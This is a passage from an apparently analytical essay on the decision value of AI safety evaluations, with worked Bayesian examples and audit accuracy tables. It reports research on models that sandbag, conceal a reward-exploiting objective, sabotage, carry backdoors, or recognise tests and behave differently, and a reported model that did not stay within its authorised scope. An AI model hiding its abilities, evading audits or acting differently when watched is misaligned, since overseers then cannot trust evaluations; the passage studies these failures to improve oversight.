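The pattern also appears in public health. *Cost-effectiveness of sentinel screening of endemic diseases alongside malaria diagnosis* (Manca, Ciminata and colleagues, 2024) compares ways to manage schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms, among school-age children in Uganda. Clinics could test children for it when they came in with suspected malaria, or health workers could treat every child or none. Judged by the number of correct diagnoses, testing with existing devices was best if between 17% and 83% of children had the disease.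 With a more accurate prototype, testing was best between about 10% and 90%.

The answer changed when they counted years of healthy life lost and the cost of care instead of correct diagnoses. For schistosomiasis alone, testing with existing devices was never the best strategy by this measure. At the 26% prevalence of rural Uganda, treating everyone was better because the drug is cheap and its side effects are usually mild. Counting correct diagnoses had favored testing because it gave credit for sparing healthy children a treatment that would have done them little harm.

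Counting correct answers can also make a useful test look useless. In the running example, someone who declares every system safe is right 97.4% of the time, while a test with 10% error rates is right only 90% of the time. The test is still worth 0.619, because its mistakes are mostly false alarms, which leave the chooser no worse off when she would have withheld anyway.

### Repeating a test

Suppose the chooser runs a test with 20% error rates twice. If the errors of the two runs are independent, a pass and a flag cancel out and the probability of danger returns to 2.6%, so she releases the system only if it passes both. A dangerous system passes both 4% of the time and a safe one 64%. The two runs are worth 0.520, compared with 0.264 for one, so the second run adds almost as much as the first.

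She can also save money by running them one at a time. If the system fails the first run, she won't release it whatever the second result is, so she needs the second run only after a pass, which happens 78% of the time. Böttcher and Felder show more generally that the order of a fixed set of tests affects the expected cost of testing but not the value of the information.

The second run adds less if the runs share errors. Suppose that in a fraction s of cases the second run reproduces the first result, because whatever caused it is still there, and that otherwise the second result is independent. The second run then adds 0.256 × (1 − s), which is 0.128 if s is 50%, 0.026 if s is 90%, and zero if the second run always gives the same result as the first.

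AI evaluations have many possible sources of shared error. Two runs may use the same prompts and the same automated grader, or leave out the same kind of misuse. The system may also recognise both as tests and behave accordingly. If 10% of dangerous systems have a capability that a certain kind of test can't bring out, repeating that test can't lower the miss rate below 10%, and in the running example the total value of the repeated tests can't exceed 0.717.

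Treating shared errors as independent can be worse than not testing at all. A single test with 30% error rates is worth nothing to the chooser, but two independent ones are worth 0.246. If the second run reproduces the first 80% of the time, two passes have a likelihood ratio of 0.39, which is just too weak to justify release. A chooser who assumes independence calculates a ratio of 0.18 and releases the system. On average she is 0.023 worse off than if she had run neither test. Good's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes she updates correctly.

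The same assumption is standard in medicine. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* describes how to check it. Researchers measure the second test's error rates separately among patients who tested positive on the first and patients who tested negative, and see whether the rates match. It adds that few people do this, and warns clinicians to be cautious about recommended sequences of tests. For AI, the same check would need a set of systems already known to be dangerous or safe.

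### Many samples from the same prompts

AI evaluators most often repeat a test by giving a model the same prompt many times, since its output can vary. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, did this with four language models and about 90 prompts covering 18 categories of risk. With three responses per prompt, the models had average safety scores between 0.77 and 0.99 out of 1, and several had no failures on most prompts. When Broadwater collected up to 100 responses per prompt, every model failed at least once on more of the prompts, and failures appeared in many more risk categories.

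Repetition was useful here because some of the error was random, as when a model that usually refused a harmful request sometimes complied. But Broadwater found that the estimates stabilized quickly, with diminishing gains in precision beyond about 20 to 50 samples per prompt. He also cautions that responses may be correlated, for example because of server conditions, in which case calculations that assume independence will overstate the certainty of the results.

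Sampling more responses to the same prompts also can't show how the model responds to prompts that nobody tried. If two responses to the same prompt have a correlation of r, then k responses to one prompt give an evaluator as much information about the average failure rate across all prompts as single responses to k / (1 + (k − 1)r) different prompts. With r at 0.5, 100 responses to one prompt are as informative as single responses to about two prompts, and adding more responses to that prompt can never make them equivalent to more than two.

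By Kaur's formula, the chooser would need about 1,940 clean results before she could release the system, but his benchmark has only 520 prompts. Running it four times would give her 2,080 results, but if the model always gives the same response to the same prompt, the extra 1,560 add no information. In that case she would need to write another 1,420 prompts, which is more work.

### What a clean result is worth when tests only find a lower bound

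Evaluators can show that a system has a dangerous capability, but if they don't find it, they may not have looked hard enough. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model this asymmetry mathematically in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They put danger on a single scale and suppose that each test is designed to detect a particular level. They estimate a system's danger as the highest level at which a test detects something. Tests for levels above the system's true level never detect anything, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

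The quality of testing at each level u is a detection rate r(u). If a system's true level is y and the threshold for unacceptable danger is y*, the probability that the tests fail to show that it has crossed the threshold is

exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y

Only tests for levels between the threshold and the system's true level can show that the system has crossed the threshold. Evaluators therefore have more chances to detect a system far above the threshold than one just above it.

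In one of their illustrations, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and the detection rate is 0.5 per level throughout, so the chance of missing a system at level 10 is just under 0.1. They then suppose that testing thins out above level 6, perhaps because the evaluators lack the resources to build harder tests, and the detection rate there falls to 0.1. The chance of a miss rises to 0.4. Quadrupling the detection rate up to level 6 would bring it back down to about 0.1, even with the same thin testing above that level.

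The model has no false alarms, so a safe system always gets a clean result, and the likelihood ratio of a clean result is therefore the miss rate. In the running example, the ratio has to be below 0.378 for the chooser to release the system. If every dangerous system is at level 10, steady testing gives a ratio of 0.08 and is worth 0.763. If testing thins out above level 6, the ratio is 0.41 and the evaluation is worth nothing, even though the evaluators would have reported the same clean result.

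Steady testing also does worse if most dangerous systems are just over the threshold. At a rate of 0.5, the chance of missing a system at level 6 is 61%. If dangerous systems are spread evenly between levels 5 and 10, the average miss rate is 37%, and the value of the evaluation falls from 0.763 to 0.029. A miss rate measured on extremely dangerous systems would greatly overstate the test's value.

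A single positive result, by contrast, is conclusive in this model because the model has no false alarms. That assumption makes the mathematics easier, but Bova and colleagues acknowledge that false positives are plausible in practice. They also say that their strong assumptions are unlikely to hold, and that it is difficult to work out detection rates from real evaluations such as those by METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that test AI models. Their figures and the values derived from them here are illustrations.

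When METR tested OpenAI's o1 model, it expected its results to give only a lower bound on what the model could do, because the evaluators had limited computing time for the agents and little time to improve the software around the model. Bova and colleagues expect competition between developers to keep that time short. They also worry that models will learn to underperform on tests, which would raise the miss rate for the systems that matter most.

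They advise dividing a fixed budget between tests near the level of current systems and tests for more severe dangers. If evaluators test only near the current level, they fall further behind as systems improve. If they test only around a distant threshold, they may not notice how quickly systems are approaching it, and may even cut spending because nothing seems to be happening. For a single release, the formula points to testing just above the danger threshold, because tests there help catch every dangerous system.

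### Results that changed a release, and precautions taken without them

Outsiders can rarely tell whether the result of a particular evaluation could have changed the developer's choice. GPT-6.1 Astra seems to be a case where the result did change it. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the public release planned for October after internal safety tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI would presumably have gone ahead with the release if the tests had come out clean, so the tests had value in the sense used here. The size of that value is harder to judge because the reports do not include how likely the tests were to raise a false alarm.

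OpenAI has also taken precautions without waiting for a conclusive result. Before releasing ChatGPT agent (July 2025) and GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026), it treated both as "High" risk, a level that calls for additional safeguards under the Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities.

This can be a sensible choice when safeguards cost much less than withholding. Suppose that adding them to a safe system costs 0.1, compared with 1 for withholding it, and that they prevent all of the harm from a dangerous one. The chooser now decides whether to release with or without safeguards, and the threshold for adding them is a probability of danger of about 0.1%. At a prior of 2.6%, she adds them. A pass on a test with 10% error rates would lower the probability only to 0.3%, so she would still add them. The test was worth 0.619 when the alternative was to withhold, but it is now worth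 nothing. To have any value, it would need error rates below about 3.6%, and even a perfect test would be worth only 0.097.

The value of another evaluation depends largely on whether the safeguards work. If they stop only some of the harm, the chooser may still need to know how dangerous the system is before deciding whether to release it at all. An evaluation of the safeguards may then be a better use of her money than another evaluation of the model.

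## What it is worth to check the evaluation itself

So far we have assumed that the chooser knows how often her test is wrong. In practice, a developer shows her a clean result and describes the method, and she has to guess how many dangerous systems that method would have missed.

Evaluators can therefore sharpen the likelihood ratio in two ways. They can get another result for the same system, which gives the chooser another ratio to multiply by, or they can find out how much a result should count, which corrects the ratio she is already using. The correction adds no new evidence about the system, but it can still reverse her choice if it turns out that a dangerous system would pass almost as often as a safe one.

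Evaluators check a test by running it on systems whose condition they already know and counting the misses and false alarms. Nobody has a collection of confirmed dangerous AI systems, so researchers make substitutes. They train an ordinary model to have a particular flaw, such as hiding its abilities, and call the result a model organism, after the mice and flies that biologists study. In a blind check, the auditors don't know which models have the flaw.

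### A check in the running example

Suppose the chooser's test has a false-alarm rate of 10% and a miss rate of either 10% or 50%, which she thinks are equally likely. For a single run, this is equivalent to a miss rate of 30%. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 1/3, just under the 0.378 she needs, so she would release after a pass. The unchecked test is worth 0.104.

Suppose she learns the true miss rate before running the test. If it is 10%, she releases after a pass as before, and the test is worth 0.619. If it is 50%, a pass lowers the probability of danger only to about 1.5%, so she withholds whatever the result, and the test is worth nothing. The average of the two is 0.310, so the check adds 0.205, about twice what the unchecked test is worth. All of the gain comes from the 50% case, where relying on the test would leave her 0.410 worse off than not testing.

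Checking the evaluation is worth nothing if she would respond to a pass the same way whatever the check's result. For example, if the evaluation's miss rate is either 10% or 30%, she would release the system after a pass in both cases.

The check doesn't have to settle the miss rate. She could run the test on a few models she knows to be dangerous, count the misses and reweight the two versions by Bayes' rule.

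| Known-dangerous models | She relies on a pass if the test misses at most | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.072 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.095 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.142 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.172 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.197 |
| No limit | – | 0.205 |

Ten models give her more than four-fifths of the full value, because miss rates of 10% and 50% are easy to tell apart. Telling miss rates of 30% and 40% apart, with a 5% chance of error either way, would take more than 200 models.

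She could spend the money on a second run instead. If the two runs err independently, running the unchecked test twice and releasing only after two passes is worth 0.454. The second run then adds 0.350, more than the check does. But if the second run simply reproduces the first result in more than about 41% of cases, the check adds more. She can also apply what she learns from the check to every later system she tests the same way, which spreads the cost of the check.

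Known-safe models matter less to this chooser, because with a miss rate of 10%, a pass would justify release even if the false-alarm rate were 70%. They matter more to someone in the low camp, who holds a prior of 0.2% and would release unless a test flagged the system. Suppose her test has a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of either 10% or 50%, equally likely. Unchecked, the test is worth nothing to her, because a flag raises the probability of danger only to about 0.6% and she would release anyway. If she learns the false-alarm rate first, the test is worth 0.039.

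### How accurate audits have been so far

The closest thing to such a check on whole AI models is the auditing game, in which auditors look for flaws that other researchers have planted. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 with a model they had trained to exploit errors in its training scores and to conceal that objective. Three of four blinded teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The game included one flawed model and no safe ones, so it can give a rough miss rate but no false-alarm rate. The miss rate is still a lower limit on the likelihood ratio of a clean result, because that ratio is the miss rate divided by the share of safe systems that pass, which can't exceed 100%.

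Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, added harmless models to the game in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. They gave a team of auditors five models, two of which were sandbagging, or hiding their abilities when tested. After 160 person-hours without training the models, the auditors had missed one of the two sandbaggers and flagged all three harmless models, in which the opposing team had planted odd behaviours to mislead them. In another phase, when they could train the models, they classified two of the five correctly. Taylor and colleagues caution that one team of auditors and ten models, including those in a trial game, are too few to estimate detection rates.

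Training a model on one correct demonstration of the task got around the problem for tests of capability, bringing out the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement was poor evidence of sandbagging. That may not matter much for a release decision, since the chooser mainly wants to know what the system can do.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a game at Anthropic in which the auditors did better. The game used three models trained to openly sabotage the company's work and two benign ones. A researcher working with an automated auditing agent identified all five correctly within two hours. The agent alone identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged the incriminating conversations individually, but lost them when it summarized thousands of transcripts.

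The chooser could use these counts in the running example. If her test's miss rate were either 10% or 50%, three catches out of three would lower the probability that she has the poor version, the one that misses 50%, from 50% to 15%. One catch out of three would raise it to 93%.

*AuditBench* is the largest of these checks. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, among them flattery and a secret loyalty to a country's interests, in 56 versions of one model, and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses. It named the planted behaviour in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which generated many varied prompts for the model to complete. On the 14 models that were hardest to audit, its average success rate across tools was 22.2%. An earlier agent, in *Building and evaluating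 alignment auditing agents* (2025), found 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

A backdoor makes a model misbehave when a hidden trigger appears. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a Microsoft scanner caught 36 of 41 backdoored models and flagged none of 13 clean ones.

Such small counts need a correction before they are turned into ratios, because a test that catches three dangerous models out of three probably has a miss rate above zero. Laplace's rule adds one imaginary miss and one imaginary catch, which makes the estimated miss rate one in five. Every small count in the table has this correction, including the false alarms.

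| Audit | Flawed models | Misses | Safe models flagged | Likelihood ratio of a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues, human teams | 1 | 1 of 4 teams | none tested | at least 0.33 |
| Taylor and colleagues, without training the models | 2 | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 | too few models to estimate |
| Treutlein and colleagues, human with agent | 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 0.27 |
| Microsoft's backdoor scanner | 41 | 5 of 41 | 0 of 13 | 0.15 |
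| Sheshadri and colleagues, chat only | 56 | 64.5% of runs | none tested | at least 0.65 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, best tool | 56 | 42.0% of runs | none tested | at least 0.42 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, hardest models | 14 | 77.8% of runs | none tested | at least 0.78 |

The chooser needs a ratio below 0.378 to release. Anthropic's audit and the scanner are both clearly below that, but the audit was tested on saboteurs that did not try to hide, and the scanner on backdoors with a fixed output. None of the *AuditBench* ratios is low enough, but the agent there has to make ten guesses about every model, so it can never report that it found nothing. The ratios instead count a run as clean if no guess was right. The 56 models also share 14 behaviours and one parent model, so they are less varied than their number suggests.

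Results differ widely between flaws, which the averages don't show. With chat alone, the agent identified a model's excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to users in 17. With summaries from Petri, an automated tool that stages long conversations with a model, it identified the animal welfare concern in 37 runs and the deference in 41. Which test has the better likelihood ratio therefore depends on which flaw the chooser is worried about.

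Some checks measure accuracy on single outputs instead of whole models. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) compared an AI judge with human labels on 320 outputs. The judge caught 85.1% of the misaligned outputs and cleared 98.9% of the others, so its approval of an output has a likelihood ratio of 0.15. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026), a guard model (an AI filter for harmful text) caught 38.8% of misaligned outputs at a false-alarm rate of 1%, so its approval has a likelihood ratio of 0.62.

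Error rates for single outputs don't carry over directly to whole models. If the guard's errors were independent, it would flag at least one of five misaligned outputs 91% of the time and at least one of 100 harmless outputs 63% of the time. An evaluator who failed a model on any flag would catch most of the bad models but would also fail most of the good ones.

### Whether measured accuracy carries over to a new system

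All these figures describe flaws that someone planted deliberately. Sheshadri and colleagues think this may make their models easier to audit than ones in which bad behaviour emerges diffusely during training. Taylor and colleagues think the error could go either way. Models trained directly to sandbag may be harder to catch than models that pick it up by accident, because they need not reason about it in writing, but it may also be easier to bring out their full abilities. The chooser can't simply correct for the difference because she doesn't know its direction.

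The same question applies to probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. In 2024 Anthropic researchers found that a probe could almost perfectly separate prompts on which a model with a planted backdoor would misbehave from those on which it wouldn't. They left open whether this would hold for deception that arises naturally. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that this can't yet be tested, because researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategically deceptive or honest. If they are right, more money for checking would first have to go toward establishing what counts as a clear example of either.

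An evaluation's result also depends on the safe systems used for comparison. Treutlein and colleagues report that the agent alone failed to single out two of the saboteurs because their benign models misbehaved more than Anthropic's production models do. All three saboteurs would have stood out beside a production model.

False-alarm rates can change with details that seem unimportant. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that at first flagged no clean models, all of which had been trained by the same recipe. When the researchers trained six clean models at other learning rates (the learning rate controls how far each training step changes a model), the detector flagged two of them. Correcting the statistic removed both false alarms, and the detector still caught every backdoored model. The researchers found the problem only because they tried a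 different recipe.

A test's miss rate can depend on its settings. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) first compared two samples from one unchanged model to confirm that his behavioural test found no difference. He then trained two small open models on medical advice and varied the share of it that was subtly harmful. One of them reasons step by step before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice when up to three-quarters of the advice was harmful, and a change appeared only at 90%. With reasoning off, its behaviour shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. Someone who measured the miss rate only with reasoning off would have greatly overestimated how well the test works with reasoning on. Kaplan recommends testing both ways.

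A check also becomes less informative over time, because the systems it covers are older than the one awaiting release. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a toy model to show how far this could go. Audits in the model only add newly found failures to those already known, so the audited rate of good behaviour is never below the true rate. If audits get worse as models grow, the audited rate can stay roughly constant while the true rate falls towards zero. Nobody has shown that real audits behave this way, but a run of equally good audit results wouldn't rule it out.

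The check is worth less if its result may not carry over to the new system. Suppose there is an even chance that the miss rate on the planted models also holds for the new system, and that otherwise the new system's miss rate is again equally likely to be 10% or 50%. The check is then worth 0.077 instead of 0.205. If the chance is below about 20%, the check is worth nothing, because the chooser would still rely on a pass even after a very bad finding about the test.

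### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave better, or perform worse, during the test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability by showing 12 models transcripts from a set of 413 evaluations and 333 real uses and asking which kind each one was. The score was AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each of the three commercial families the newest model did best.

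Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, since a model that can't tell when asked probably won't notice by itself. They add that this assumes models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. Evaluators can also count how often a model's written reasoning mentions that it may be in a test. That share rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Anthropic figures that Li and colleagues cite. The share is a lower limit on awareness, because a model can notice without writing it down. In the system card, or report, that accompanies Mythos 5, Anthropic calls the rates of such awareness "significant, and not always verbalized".

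A model's ability to recognise a test matters to the chooser only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on that is mixed. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals of test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, it saw modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse, and little effect elsewhere. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the company's doubt about what this means. Looking for signs of a test may be how the model spots misuse, in which case it would do the same with real users. Mowshowitz thinks this shouldn't be hard to test. Kaplan found that the questions that looked most like tests revealed as much change in his models as the other questions did. He also cites work in which reasoning models that said they were in a test behaved much as they otherwise would.

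None of this gives the share of dangerous systems that pass because they recognise the test. Kaplan mentions a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. That was reasonable if the evaluator thought the model would do well whether or not it was safe, since the likelihood ratio of a good result would then be close to 1.

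### The floor under a clean record

If one in ten dangerous systems always passes, because it recognises the test or has a flaw the test can't reveal, the likelihood ratio of a clean record can't fall below 0.1. If the test catches 90% of the other dangerous systems on each run and never raises a false alarm, the ratio is 0.19 after one pass, 0.109 after two and 0.101 after three, and further runs barely lower it.

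Someone who took the 19% miss rate at face value and treated the runs as independent would calculate a likelihood ratio of 0.007 after three passes. With the chooser's prior of 2.6%, that would put the probability of danger at about 0.02%, when the true figure is 0.27%. Her choice would be the same, since both figures are below the 1% threshold. But a developer who reported 0.02% would understate the probability of danger by a factor of about 15.

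With a higher prior or higher stakes, the floor can prevent release however many times the system passes. If the probability of danger before testing is above about 9%, clean repeats can't bring it below 1%. Someone who thinks a dangerous release is 1,000 times as bad as a delay would release only if the probability were below about 0.1%, and such a test can't bring it that low unless she started below about 1%. If she started at 2.6%, she would have to withhold the system even after a thousand passes.

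Adding a test with different blind spots lowers the floor. If a second kind of test also permanently misses 10% of dangerous systems, but its misses are independent of the first test's, the two together have a floor of about 0.01. Kaplan's experiment gives some reason to think such tests exist. While the reasoning model's answers looked unchanged, readings of its internal activations changed steadily with the share of harmful advice. Outside evaluators often can't use this method, because developers of closed models don't give them access to the internals.

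Showing that the floor is low would take a large check. To be 95% confident that a test misses fewer than 10% of dangerous systems, evaluators would have to run it on 29 known-dangerous models and catch every one. To be as confident that it misses fewer than 1%, they would have to catch all of 299 models. The models would also have to resemble the dangerous systems that developers might build, including any that recognise tests. *AuditBench* has 56 models, and its best tool missed the planted behaviour in 42% of runs.

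## When one kind of information makes the other unnecessary

The chooser could pay both to settle the base rate and to test the system, but doing both isn't worth the sum of the two values. Settling the base rate is worth 0.400 to her and a test with 10% error rates is worth 0.619. The sum, 1.019, is more than the 0.974 that certainty about the system would be worth. Once she has one kind of information, the other may be worth less to her than before, or nothing. With other camps or another test, it may be worth more.

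### Why certainty about the system is worth at least as much

For a single release, a perfect test of the system is always worth at least as much as a perfect answer to the dispute over the base rate. To see why, let s be the state of the system (dangerous or safe), let a be the option the chooser picks, and let the rival base rates bᵢ have weights wᵢ. Then

Σ wᵢ · minₐ E[loss(a, s) | bᵢ] ≥ Σ wᵢ · E[minₐ loss(a, s) | bᵢ]

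where E is the average over the two states. On the left, the chooser knows the base rate, so she picks one option for each base rate and keeps to it whether the system is safe or dangerous. On the right, she picks the best option for each state, and no fixed option can do better than that. The right side is also her expected loss if she knows the state and nothing about the base rate, because the best option for a safe system is the same whether safe systems are common or rare.

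In the running example, the right side is zero and the left side is 0.974 − 0.400 = 0.574. The left side would be zero only if each camp put the base rate at 0% or 100%, because learning which camp was right would then also reveal whether the system was dangerous.

If the proof makes the chooser certain that this system is safe, the weight on the high camp falls only from 50% to 48.8%, so she learns hardly anything about the next system. An answer about the base rate would help with both systems.

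### Blackwell's ordering

No real test is perfect, so the useful comparison is between an imperfect test and research on the base rate. The statistician David Blackwell proved the standard result on such comparisons in 1951. He defined an experiment as anything that produces results with known probabilities in each state of the world. If someone with only the results of experiment A could imitate experiment B by adding random noise, every decision maker does at least as well with A as with B, whatever their prior and whatever is at stake. Conversely, if A is at least as good as B for every decision maker, B is a noisy version of A.

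Settling the base rate is an experiment on the system in this sense. With equal weights on the camps, the answer would favour the low camp for 3.8% of dangerous systems and 51.2% of safe ones, so it works like a test with a miss rate of 3.8% and a false-alarm rate of 48.8%. The formula for the value of a test gives 0.400 again. A perfect test is better for everyone because it reveals the system's state, and someone who knew the state could imitate settling the base rate with a random number generator, naming the low camp 3.8% of the time for a dangerous system and 51.2% of the time for a safe one.

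Neither a test with 10% error rates nor settling the base rate is better for every decision maker. By Blackwell's theorem, when each experiment has two possible results, A is better than B for every decision maker only if A's reassuring result lowers the odds of danger at least as far as B's does and A's alarming result raises them at least as far. The test divides the odds by 9 after a pass and multiplies them by 9 after a flag. Settling the base rate divides them by about 13 if the low camp is right and roughly doubles them if the high camp is. So the test can raise the odds further, but settling the base rate can lower them further.

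Whether testing the system or settling the base rate is worth more depends on the stakes. If a dangerous release is 99 times as bad as withholding a safe system, the test is worth 0.619 and settling the base rate 0.400. If it is 300 times as bad, the chooser needs stronger reassurance before she releases, and the test is worth 0.097 and settling the base rate 0.199. The ranking reverses when a dangerous release is about 236 times as bad. A test with error rates below about 7% is worth more at any stakes, because passing it is stronger evidence of safety than learning that the low camp is right.

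In most pairs of experiments, neither is better for everyone. A laboratory therefore can't justify spending on evaluations rather than base-rate research just by pointing out that evaluations examine the actual system. It also has to show that they are accurate enough for the stakes.

### When the chooser needs only one of them

The table gives the value of a test in the running example, alone and combined with an answer about the base rate. It assumes that the miss rate and false-alarm rate are equal.

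| Error rates | Test alone | Both | Added by settling the base rate after the test | Added by the test after settling the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.797 | 0.797 | 0 | 0.397 |
| 10% | 0.619 | 0.619 | 0 | 0.219 |
| 15% | 0.442 | 0.442 | 0 | 0.042 |
| 20% | 0.264 | 0.400 | 0.136 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.087 | 0.400 | 0.313 | 0 |
| 30% | 0 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0 |

If the test errs 10% of the time, the chooser would follow it whichever camp was right, so settling their dispute can't change her choice once she has the result. If the low camp is right, a flag raises the probability of danger from 0.2% to about 1.8%, so she withholds. If the high camp is right, a pass lowers it from 5% to about 0.6%, so she releases.

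At 20%, she would ignore the test whichever camp was right. A flag raises the low camp's estimate only from 0.2% to 0.8%, and a pass lowers the high camp's only from 5% to 1.3%, so neither estimate crosses the 1% threshold.

Log odds, the logarithm of the odds, give a general rule because a test result shifts everyone's log odds by the same amount, whatever their prior. In natural logarithms, the low camp is 1.62 below the danger threshold and the high camp is 1.65 above it. A test with 10% error rates shifts log odds by 2.20, enough to move either camp across the threshold. A test with 20% error rates shifts them by 1.39, too little to move either. The test makes settling the base rate unnecessary if its shift is larger than every camp's distance from the threshold, and settling the base rate makes the test unnecessary if the shift is smaller than every camp's distance. Only a test with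 error rates between about 16.1% and 16.6% would move one camp across the threshold and not the other.

The weaker test is still worth 0.264 to someone who doesn't know which camp is right, because her prior of 2.6% is only 0.97 from the threshold, closer than either camp's prior. Settling the dispute moves her too far from the threshold for the test to change her decision.

These figures assume the test is equally accurate whichever camp is right. That may be false, because dangerous systems could be common for the same reason they are hard to catch, such as a tendency to hide what they can do. Suppose the 10% test misses 10% of dangerous systems if the low camp is right but 50% if the high camp is right. The test alone is then worth nothing, while settling the base rate alone is still worth 0.400 and the two together are worth 0.439.

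### When each needs the other

Suppose one camp puts the base rate at 1.5% and the other at 8.5%, and the only available test has error rates of 25%. With the camps weighted equally, the prior is 5%, so the chooser withholds, at an expected loss of 0.950.

Settling the base rate alone is worth nothing to her, because both figures, 1.5% and 8.5%, are above the 1% threshold. The test alone is also worth nothing, because a pass lowers the probability of danger only to about 1.7%. But if she learns that the low camp is right and the system then passes, the probability falls from 1.5% to 0.5%, and she releases it. The test is worth 0.368 if she knows the base rate is 1.5% and nothing if she knows it is 8.5%, so settling the base rate and running the test are together worth 0.184.

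On the log-odds scale, a pass on this test lowers the chooser's estimate by 1.10. To reach her threshold, she needs a drop of 1.65 from 5%, but only 0.41 from 1.5%. Settling the base rate in favour of the low camp therefore allows the test to change her decision, whereas in the running example it meant the test no longer could.

A funder who values each proposal separately would reject both, and so would one who buys the most valuable item first and stops when nothing adds value. To find the 0.184, a funder has to value the two proposals together.

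A more accurate test can make settling the base rate unnecessary. With 15% error rates, the test is worth 0.065 alone and 0.307 with the base rate, so the base rate still matters. With 5% error rates, the test is worth 0.655 and settling the base rate adds nothing, because both camps would follow the result.

### Substitutes and complements

Decision analysts have known for decades that values of information don't generally add. *The value of information from multiple sources of uncertainty in decision analysis* (1989) notes that analysts usually value one source of uncertainty at a time, and shows that these separate values add up only under certain conditions. *Additivity of Information Value in Two‐Act Linear Loss Decisions with Normal Priors* (Keisler, 2005) derives conditions under which perfect information about two independent risks together is worth more than the sum of the values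 of perfect information about each. Keisler's setting, like the release decision, has two options and losses that are linear in the unknown, although his unknowns follow a bell curve. He writes that this matters for how risk managers divide their resources.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* divides the value of a signal to someone who already has another signal by its value alone, and proves that the ratio can be any number from zero up. In its example of a high ratio, a disease affects 0.1% of people. A doctor and an AI system each flag 70% of ill patients and 1% of healthy ones, using different evidence. One flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, but two raise it to 83.1%. If the doctor treats only patients whose probability of disease is above 50%, for example, neither signal is useful without the other. At the other extreme, an AI system that reads the same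 X-ray as an expert adds almost nothing to what the expert already knows.

Economists borrow the terms substitutes and complements from the study of goods. In *When are signals complements or substitutes?*, Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer (2013) define them strictly for signals. Two signals are complements if each becomes more valuable when the other is available, and substitutes if each becomes less valuable, and either relation must hold in every decision problem. The general condition is a Blackwell comparison between two auxiliary signals, and the paper gives an explicit version for two states and two possible results per signal.

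Settling the base rate and testing the system don't meet either standard in the running example. If a dangerous release is 99 times as bad as a delay, a test with 20% error rates is worth 0.264 alone and nothing once the base rate is settled. A developer who accepts that figure should settle the base rate and skip the test. If a dangerous release is 700 times as bad, the threshold for withholding falls to about 0.14%. Both camps would then withhold, and a pass alone isn't enough to justify release, so settling the base rate and running the test are worth nothing separately and 0.259 together. A regulator who accepts 700 should do both or neither, even though she agrees with the developer about the camps and the test's accuracy.

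### What to buy first

In the running example, the order matters because the right first purchase makes the other one unnecessary. If the test has 10% error rates, the chooser should run it and stop there. If she settled the base rate first, she would still want the test, which would add 0.219, and the money spent on the base rate would have been wasted for this release. If the test has 20% error rates, she should settle the base rate and skip the test.

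Suppose she doesn't know which of these tests she has, and thinks error rates of 10% and 20% are equally likely. If the test is her only option, finding out its error rate is worth nothing, because she would follow the result in either case. If she could settle the base rate instead, finding out the error rate is worth 0.068, because she would then know which of the two to choose. Learning a test's error rate can therefore be valuable even when it wouldn't change how she responds to the result.

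When she needs both kinds of information, the order affects only the cost. Böttcher and Felder show that a sequence of medical tests should start with the one that is cheaper and more likely to make the rest unnecessary. If the two camps put the base rate at 1.5% and 8.5%, settling the base rate first makes the test unnecessary half the time, when the high camp turns out to be right. Running the test first makes settling the base rate unnecessary only when the test flags the system, which happens 27.5% of the time. She should therefore settle the base rate first unless it costs more than about 1.8 times as much as the test.

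### Why a little information can be worth nothing

The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved in 1984 that, under certain conditions, the marginal value of information is zero when one has no information. Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, restate and extend the theorem. In one example, a firm spends θ hours on market research before deciding what to do in an uncertain market. It learns nothing from zero hours, and V(θ) is its best expected profit after θ hours.

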